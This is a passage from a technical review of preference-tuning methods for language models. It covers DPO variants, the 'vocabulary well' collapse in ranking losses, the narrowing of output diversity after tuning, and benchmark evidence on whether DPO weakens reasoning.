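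A software error also caused many runs with different seeds to process the data in the same order. Li corrected it and repeated five of the methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 points, so IPO's advantage may be real. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the variants at 1.5 billion parameters, but in a smaller comparison at 7 billion it scored highest, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

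Li measured accuracy but not the probabilities of the chosen answers, so the comparison cannot show which variants prevent displacement. Two smaller comparisons also do not support a general replacement for DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found no consistent advantage for IPO, ORPO or two other variants in preliminary tests on writing product reviews.

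The second comparison, in *PVminerLLM2* (2026), used pairs of nearly identical answers, where one would expect entanglement to do the most damage. The models extracted coded information from patients' messages, and the researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of extracted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes found. DPO-Positive scored 72.4%, DPO 70.2% and IPO 54.5%. Both DPO and IPO did worse than the supervised model. This ranking is consistent with the idea that protecting the chosen answer matters more on such pairs than limiting the margin, but the researchers tested only one small model and did not isolate that cause.

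## Better rankings, broken text

When preference tuning makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, the lost probability can end up on a single token that appears in neither. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports models that ranked answers almost perfectly but could no longer write readable text.

### A model that could rank but not write

Their main experiment used Llama-2-7B and 5,383 lists of four answers about driving, ordered by the severity of their physical consequences. The score s of an answer is its average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference model. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the loss for one list is

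loss = −Σₖ log( exp(βsₖ) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(βsⱼ) ), for k = 1, 2, 3

This loss extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists. It trains the policy to favour the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. For two answers, it reduces to −log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻)).

After three passes through the data, the model gave the best answer the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated "textt", a fragment that the original model gave almost no probability. Across all positions in the rejected answers, 89% of the probability that other tokens lost went to "textt".

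### A shift that both answers share

Li and colleagues compared the final hidden states of the trained and original models on the same text. Razin and colleagues call these states hidden embeddings in their account of DPO. Li and colleagues split the difference at each position into the average difference over all positions and answers, which they call the common-mode offset, and a residual specific to that position.

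Offsets calculated from different rejected answers pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine above 0.97 (1 means an identical direction). The cosine between the offsets of chosen and rejected answers was 0.83 to 0.996, so training had moved the hidden states of both kinds of answer in similar directions.

Like the DPO loss, the ranking loss does not change if every score falls by the same amount. Suppose a shared shift lowers one score by 29.5 nats and the other by 30.5, with β = 0.12:

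| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of chosen answer | −2.0 | −31.5 |
| Score of rejected answer | −2.5 | −33.0 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ranking loss | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The loss improves slightly and the ranking stays correct, even though a typical token of the chosen answer is now several trillion times less likely. A supervised loss on the chosen answer would have risen from 2.0 to 31.5.

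The measured offsets behaved much like this. In four collapsing runs, adding the offset to the original model lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token and changed the margin by an average of 0.2 to 2.7 nats. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell by an average of 29.2 nats for chosen answers and 30.1 for rejected ones. Random shifts of the same length also moved the two scores mostly together, but by only about 0.3 to 2.2 nats.

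This explains why the loss does not stop the shift, but not why the shift starts. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone also produced a shared offset, though it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss seems to determine the harmful direction, plausibly because raising the logit of one unrelated token lowers the probability of every rejected token at once. Gradient entanglement then carries the change over to the chosen answers.

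### From the shift to a single token

The offset adds the same amount to a given token's logit at every position. Suppose the original model's most likely next token has a logit 20 nats higher than that of "textt". If the offset raises "textt" by 10 nats relative to that token, "textt" is still 10 nats behind. If the offset raises "textt" by 25 nats, "textt" becomes about 150 times as likely as that token. The same shift applies at the next position, so the model writes "textt" again. Li and colleagues call a token that absorbs probability in this way a vocabulary well.

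They define the dose as the offset's gain for the well token divided by the original gap, which gives 0.5 and 1.25 in the two cases. Across 510 training snapshots, the well token was never the most likely one at a majority of rejected positions while the median dose was below 1. That threshold follows from the definition if the offset acts alone, but the snapshots also show that the residuals did not produce a well below it. A dose above 1 did not guarantee a well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the ordinary fragment "e" reached 2.75, but the samples stayed nearly as fluent as the original model's.

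Wells often form on rare tokens with unusually long unembedding vectors, because the same shift raises their logits more. These tokens typically start 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, whereas squeezing moves probability to tokens that are already likely. Wells can also form on ordinary tokens, as when Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "Conf" on UltraFeedback, a much broader preference dataset.

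### Testing the cause

Li and colleagues intervened on the offset in four ways:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the offset to the original model's hidden states | The well token leads at nearly every position in the rejected answers | Adding only the residuals rarely does this |
| Add the offset while the original model writes | The well token dominates on every unseen prompt | Random shifts of the same length produce no well |
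| Hide the offset from the loss during training | No well forms | Ordinary training produces a well |
| Subtract half the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model | Degenerate outputs fall from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts | Correcting only the well token's logit leaves 22% degenerate |

To hide the offset, they subtracted it from the hidden states before calculating the loss on rejected answers. Pointing the offset at an unrelated token then no longer lowered those answers' scores. The offset kept most of its length but turned away from the directions of the vocabulary's tokens. In another test, they removed the part of the offset that pointed at the well token and added the rest to the original model, which then collapsed onto a different token.

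Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the repetition. The fourth also shows that the model had never learned to produce the answer format in its training data, a failure that ranking accuracy did not measure. With the offset's effect halved, the model wrote normal text but did not use that format.

### How widely the collapse occurred

On the driving lists, 14 of 17 base models collapsed. Six collapsed within the standard three passes through the data, and the other eight took nine or eighteen. The researchers trained two of the three remaining models for at most nine passes.

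The count includes models whose text was mostly intact. Li and colleagues counted a collapse if most of the lost probability went to one token or if most samples were degenerate. In 11 of the 14 models, most samples repeated themselves or cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, neither kind of failure affected more than 22% of samples.

Most runs trained only a small set of added weights, but the collapse also occurs when training updates every parameter. The researchers used two earlier runs of this kind on Llama-2-7B to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

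The driving dataset is narrow, and the survey of 17 models used only that dataset. Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed on UltraFeedback, so the failure does not require narrow data, but these results don't show how many other models would fail on broader data. Only the main settings had repeated runs, with three seeds each.

### Why the choice of loss matters

The main loss is unusually aggressive. It comes from preference ranking optimisation (PRO). In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) added a supervised term to PRO to keep the text fluent. When they removed that term, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text, fell from 21.5 to 9.9, while a reward model's score fell only from 55.4 to 53.3. Li and colleagues' main runs also left out the supervised term.

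Li and colleagues compare losses by their demand, the margin per token at which a loss almost stops pushing the answers apart. They set this point at βm = 5, where m is the margin and the push is about 1% of its initial strength. For the per-token loss with β = 0.12, the demand is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, which averaged 182 tokens, so at β = 0.1 its demand is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

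SimPO lies between the two. It also averages log-probabilities and omits the reference model, but it uses a much larger β and a target margin γ. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The table compares runs on UltraFeedback with three passes through the data (standard) or nine (long). The last column shows how often a public reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

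| Loss and starting model | Length | Demand (nats) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2 base | Standard | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | Standard | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base, all parameters | Standard | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base, all parameters | Long | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
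| SimPO, Llama-3 after supervised training | Standard | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3 after supervised training | Long | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2 base | Standard | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2 base | Long | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO also produced a shared offset, but it was small and spread thinly across the vocabulary, so it caused no collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this protection to DPO's low demand. DPO's reference model does not explain it, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference.

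SimPO collapsed only in long runs that started from base models and updated every parameter. The collapse also occurred with Llama-3.1-8B. Meng and colleagues had seen no collapse in their own well-tuned runs, but warned that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerated.

Text can also break down without a well. After standard SimPO training from a base model, the samples became strings of unrelated words, which the repetition measure did not detect. The per-token loss damaged the text in a similar way at β = 10, where its demand is only 0.5 nats. Adding SimPO's offset to the original model did not reproduce these strings, so the common-mode offset alone cannot explain them.

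The DPO runs also do not show that DPO is generally immune to repetition. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, finds that DPO-tuned models fall into repetitive loops more readily. It links this to a lower probability of ending the answer, which can happen without a vocabulary well.

### Ranking accuracy and the choice of checkpoint

Li and colleagues measured how accurately 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback ranked unseen response pairs. They also used a public reward model to compare each trained model's outputs with the original model's on 300 prompts, with one sample per prompt. Runs that ranked pairs more accurately tended to win these comparisons less often, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78. A second reward model gave −0.79.

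The correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups of runs. Six runs, which used DPO or included a supervised term, had accuracies of 63–66% and won 52–68% of comparisons. The other eleven had accuracies of 67–76% and won 6–26%. Within those eleven, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.3. Higher ranking accuracy is therefore no evidence of better text when the runs use different losses, but the overall correlation does not mean that each gain in accuracy makes the text worse. Reward models, rather than people, judged the comparisons.

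The SimPO runs that began after supervised training are closer to ordinary practice. The long run had higher ranking accuracy than the standard run (75% against 67%) but won a smaller share of its comparisons (34% against 63%). A developer who chose between the two models by ranking accuracy would pick the one that writes worse, and a test for repetition would not reveal the mistake.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can also diverge within a single training run. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO training. Both measures rose at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

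The two measures can diverge because ranking tests use fixed answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that such tests don't measure how likely the model is to write those answers. In the worked example above, the model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it would almost never write either.

Developers therefore need to judge fresh samples when they choose a checkpoint. The offset may also give an early warning. In seven of nine collapsing models, the future well token was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 steps before that token took over. Li and colleagues found this by looking back at finished runs, so nobody has shown that the warning works during training.

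### What prevented the collapse

The researchers' remedy keeps the offset out of the loss, penalises the offset's length or its largest effects on the logits, and adds a supervised term on the best answer. They compared it with three existing remedies, each added to the ranking loss, by training Llama-2-7B for nine passes through the driving data. One of the three, N-DPO, keeps the answers' average log-probabilities close to the reference model's.

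| Remedy | Lost probability going to one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Offset control with a supervised term | 20% | 6–12% |

Only offset control prevented a well. It also prevented one in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with little loss of ranking accuracy. In a separate test, a penalty on the overall size of the logits failed. The penalty shrank the scale of the logits 2.5-fold, but about 65% of the lost probability still went to one token, compared with 74% without the penalty.

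The supervised term left a well but produced the fewest degenerate samples. Li and colleagues explain that the well can move past the end of the desired answer, where the term has no effect. A user might never see it there, though it could appear if the model kept writing.

On UltraFeedback, most of the remedy's benefit seems to come from the supervised term. Runs with that term alone won 64% of comparisons with the original model, and runs with the full remedy won 65%. Runs that hid the offset and penalised its effect on the logits, but had no supervised term, won only 17%. DPO won 66–68% without any of these additions.

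Offset control also has limits in longer training. After eighteen passes, much of the probability OLMo-2 lost still went to families of related words and very rare tokens, even with an added penalty on the residuals.

The strongest case for offset control is training on ranked lists. On the driving data, models trained on lists correctly ordered 82–92% of pairs of unseen rejected answers, while models trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers correctly ordered only 17–27%. This advantage disappeared on UltraFeedback.

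## Fewer different answers after tuning

Preference tuning can narrow the range of a model's answers while each answer stays fluent, so someone who reads only one may notice nothing wrong. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories by one model that all begin "Without a goodbye". In each, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind.

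### Variety within and across prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using data from Stiennon and colleagues, and then tuned it using PPO with β = 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling and some published models that follow general instructions.

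To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared the summaries of the same post in three ways. They also took one summary of each post and compared these across posts. If variety falls on this second measure, the model is writing more similar text whatever the prompt.

| Measure | What it captures | Within a prompt, after PPO | Across prompts, after PPO |
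|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, adjusted for length | Wording | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | Meaning | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Contradictions minus entailments | Logical content | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its answers varied across prompts about as much as the supervised model's, or more, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of variety across prompts. Models from another family, OPT, showed the same trends at several sizes. The evidence comes only from summarisation, because early tests on instruction following found no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

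Tuning also improved performance on unfamiliar inputs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the supervised model on news articles, although both were trained only on Reddit posts. Both models' quality fell by about the same amount from Reddit to news. The PPO model's advantage was clearest on instructions with several linked steps, where its performance dropped much less than the supervised model's.

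When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β, both performance and variety within a prompt fell, even though a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also list overly strong KL penalties as a cause of collapse, yet their theorem implies that removing the penalty causes collapse, which is consistent with Korbak and Perez. The theorem describes the optimum, which a real PPO run may not reach.

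### Narrowing with a correct reward

Even a perfect reward model can lead to narrowing. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model has learned this exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula for the optimal policy gives

π⋆(A)/π⋆(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

The table below shows how often the policy answers A at each value of β, assuming the reference model gives each answer half the time. The last column repeats the calculation for a preference of 51 to 49.

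| β | Share of A if 60% prefer it | Share of A if 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 69% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Tuning maximises average reward minus a penalty, and A always gets a slightly higher reward than B, so weakening the penalty shifts the policy towards A. At β = 1, the policy matches the human proportions only because the reference model gives A and B equally often. If the reference model gave A 20% of the time, the policy would give A 27% of the time.

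Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no influence on the policy. They argue that early stopping cannot fully remove the bias, because training moves towards an optimum that is itself biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family does not remove it either.

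### A penalty that keeps the proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose a different objective:

maximise E( r(y) − log π(y) )

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, so this objective rewards variety directly. It has no reference model. At its optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 60% for A and 40% for B in the example.

They also prove that no essentially different penalty works. Suppose the penalty is some function R of an answer's probability π. For the optimum to match the human proportions, R must satisfy

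πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

The solutions are −log π + C₁ + C₂/π, and the two constants do not affect which policy is best. The usual KL penalty has this form only if β is 1 and the reference model is uniform.

The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum. It also assumes that the reward model is accurate and that people choose among many answers in proportion to exp(r(y)), which extends the Bradley–Terry model beyond pairs. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

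In practice, the plain version produced nonsense. Perplexity was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. This is probably because nearly all possible strings are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token strings. If only one were sensible and the rest all scored alike, the sensible one would need a reward about 22 higher than the others to get half the probability. A reference model normally prevents this because it already gives nonsense almost no probability.

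Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a version that applies the entropy term only to meaningful answers and heavily penalises the rest. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure agreement with the reward model, so they do not show that the policy matched people's preferences any better.

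Matching people's preferences also applies to individual texts rather than to the opinions they express. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 60 to 40, and a model can recommend coffee in ten equally good phrasings but tea in only one. Each coffee phrasing gets 1.5 times the probability of the tea answer, so the model recommends coffee 94% of the time.

### A preference for typical text

If two answers have exactly the same reward, the usual objective leaves their proportions as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for narrowing even among equally good answers. They argue that annotators favour typical text, because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Leaving out a noise term, they model the learned reward as

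r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

where u(y) is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π₀(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

A γ above 1 exaggerates the differences in how often the reference model produces equally useful answers. Suppose the reference model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the tuned model produces them 95%, 4% and 0.4% of the time.

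The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 when one pretrained model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more typical and more helpful, so some of the measured bias toward typical answers could reflect a real difference in helpfulness. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect but do not give its size in a training run.

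### How much variety prompting recovers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers together with a probability for each. Their reasoning is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, this raised variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

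| | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain request slightly helped a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but lowered GPT-4o's coverage. Probabilities may still help with poems and stories, where the human ratings favour them more clearly.

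### Supervised and preference stages

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety in poems at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. With ordinary prompts, variety fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. More than half of the variety was lost before preference tuning began, so biased preferences at that stage cannot be the whole cause. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety, while ordinary prompts kept 23.8%.

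Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the stages more closely in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
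|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when a model loses variety in its answers. DPO removed little variety from Think because little remained by that stage. Models that skipped both the training on examples and DPO, and went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, kept 93% of their variety but were much less accurate.

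The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, whose answers had already become less varied, and it restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two versions also differed in format and in their preference pairs.

On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's stories had become more varied overall. Kirk and colleagues had earlier seen both kinds of variety fall.

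Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. This did not restore variety, and they conclude that changes made when a model is run cannot solve the problem alone. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one such change, and Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the variety by prompting for several answers in one reply. This lets the model take its earlier answers into account, whereas Karouzos and colleagues sampled each answer separately.

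### When narrowing does harm

Some of the narrowing comes from removing wrong answers. To separate this from a real loss of options, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 38% on another programming test, 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

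A loss of variety among correct answers matters when a developer samples many attempts. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think still scored higher, because it started at 93% and the pretrained model at 56%. The disadvantage is clearer on HumanEval, where Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

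Majority voting over repeated samples made every model tested less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, because the answers converged on the misconception. Concentrating probability on fewer answers can also cause overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) attributes this link to earlier work, and a later section examines it.

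Tuning made the Olmo models' stories better but more alike. A language model judge preferred them to the pretrained model's stories more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who wants one story benefits, but a writer looking for ideas or a magazine receiving thousands of submissions may not.

Losing variety may matter more on contested questions, where Think lost 78% of its variety of meaning on one dataset. Similarity measures cannot show which views disappeared. Think's answers still often contradicted one another, which could reflect remaining disagreement or just inconsistency. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on how large the majority is, but if a model always gives the majority's choice, the chain can't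 tell a 55% majority from a 90% one.

Matching human proportions can, however, satisfy fewer users than always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60% of users want answer A, 40% want B, and the model has no information about which group a user belongs to. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Narrowing is therefore the right result when each user needs one answer, but preserving the proportions matters when someone uses many answers together, as in a simulated survey.

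## Does preference tuning weaken reasoning?

Preference tuning can make a model please its users more but perform worse on tasks the tuning did not cover, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. This loss can affect any ability, from translation to programming. It is hard to establish whether it affects reasoning (reaching a correct conclusion through several dependent steps), because most tests also require knowledge, careful reading or a particular answer format.

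### The original alignment tax

The best-known early case comes from the InstructGPT project. After PPO, the models did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, and only DROP has much to do with reasoning:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage |
| DROP | Count, compare and calculate with facts from a passage |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a text |
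| WMT 2015 | Translate from French to English |

The researchers reduced these losses by mixing pretraining back into the reinforcement learning. They added a term to the objective:

γ · E(log π(x))

where x is a text from the pretraining data and γ is the weight of the new term. Labelers liked the resulting answers as much as before. The new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, and even at 100 times the usual β the losses on DROP and SQuAD remained. A likely reason is that the KL term measures drift only on the policy's answers to the training prompts, so the policy can change its behaviour on other kinds of text at no cost.

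Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a remedy that needs no further training. They average the model's parameters from before tuning (θ₀) and after it (θ₁):

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Intermediate values of α gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than the other methods they compared. Varying α across layers improved the trade-off further. Their benchmarks again covered reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation, so the results provide little evidence about longer chains of reasoning.

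### Benchmarks before and after DPO

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, mostly tests knowledge. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that each take several steps of arithmetic, comes closer to testing reasoning. Three papers that compare training methods include scores from before and after DPO.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) both tuned supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. *FocalPO* also tuned Llama-3-8B on pairs of the model's own answers. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1 models on conversations where the assistant must obey several constraints at once.

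| Model | Source | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, β = 0.01 | Liu and colleagues | 38.8 → 31.8 | 59.7 → 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B, β = 0.1 | Saeidi and colleagues | 26.8 → 30.6 | 60.9 → 59.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 → 75.4 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 87.5 → 84.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Huang and colleagues | 94.9 → 95.5 | – |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about one point. Mistral's seven-point drop is too large to attribute to the choice of problems. However, each row of the table seems to come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different score.

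The two Mistral results are opposite, although both groups used the same learning rate and preference data. Liu and colleagues used a β ten times smaller, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, but Saeidi and colleagues used much smaller batches and so made about 16 times as many updates. The starting models' GSM8K scores also differed by 12 points before preference tuning. Differences in the starting models or in how the two groups ran the test may therefore matter as much as β.

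The effect of DPO varied with the kind of problem. Saeidi and colleagues also ran seven benchmarks of common-sense, causal and logical reasoning. The average of the individual scores rose from 66.1% before DPO to 68.3% after it, though the paper misprints the second figure as 65.64%. About two-thirds of the gain came from one test, which asks whether sentences about sport are plausible. On a test of formal fallacies, the closest of the seven to pure logic, the score barely changed, from 51.4% to 51.3%. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, since the test asks only whether an argument is valid.

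A different loss can avoid the fall. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a KTO version of Mistral-7B scored 46.6% on GSM8K, well above the supervised model. They downloaded the KTO model from its developers, so its training may have differed in other ways. But KTO also had the highest GSM8K score, 34.7%, in the first of Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, where one team trained all the models on the same data.

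Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less ability from preference tuning. Their evidence comes from two sizes of Llama-3.1, tuned for one purpose. After DPO, the smaller model solved two fewer of HumanEval's 164 programming problems and the larger model solved three fewer. These differences are too small to show a trend in either direction.

### Which preference pairs do the damage

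In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the preference data. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies. They measured general ability as the model's average score on GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval, a school science test and an instruction-following test.

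They sorted the pairs by each of three features in turn, divided each ordering into five groups of equal size, and trained a separate model on each group. The table compares the groups with the lowest and highest risk scores, with ranking accuracy measured on unseen pairs.

| Feature | Loss of general ability, lowest → highest (points) | Gain in ranking accuracy, lowest → highest (points) |
|---|---|---|
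| How strongly the reference model already favours one answer, per token | 0.08 → 3.48 | 3.33 → 1.75 |
| Difference in length between the answers | 0.38 → 2.19 | 3.20 → 3.12 |
| Similarity of wording to the general benchmarks | 0.95 → 0.85 | 3.80 → 1.67 |

Kim and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a preference pair if the reference model already strongly prefers the chosen answer, yet DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities. If the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large change to the parameters.

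Length matters because DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02 nats. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the preference margin grows by 2 nats, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

The groups were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between them. This experiment is therefore the paper's best evidence that the choice of pairs affects the tax.

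The researchers then combined the three features into one risk score and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The next table gives the results for the harmlessness comparisons.

| Training data | General ability (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| All pairs | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| A random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 |
| The selected 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 |

For this model, random selection preserved almost as much general ability as careful selection, so most of the benefit came from training on far less data. Careful selection made more difference for Qwen2.5-7B, whose general ability fell by 1.5 points after training on the full dataset, 0.7 after training on a random 5% and 0.1 after training on the selected 5%.

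Careful selection also improved ranking accuracy, but Li and colleagues showed with their collapsed models that better ranking accuracy does not mean better text. The average over five benchmarks also does not show how much of the loss was in reasoning.

### A sweep of beta

Pollanen (2026) claims in *The Viscosity of Logic* that small changes in β can switch a model's logical ability on or off. Pollanen tuned the pretrained models Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step.

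Pollanen tested the models with 14 short probes, including three on logic (two syllogisms and an ordering problem). Each probe's score is the average log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The table gives some of the results for Mistral-7B. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

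| β | Logic score | Arithmetic score | Preference margin | Margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 2.68 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 4.5 | 375 |
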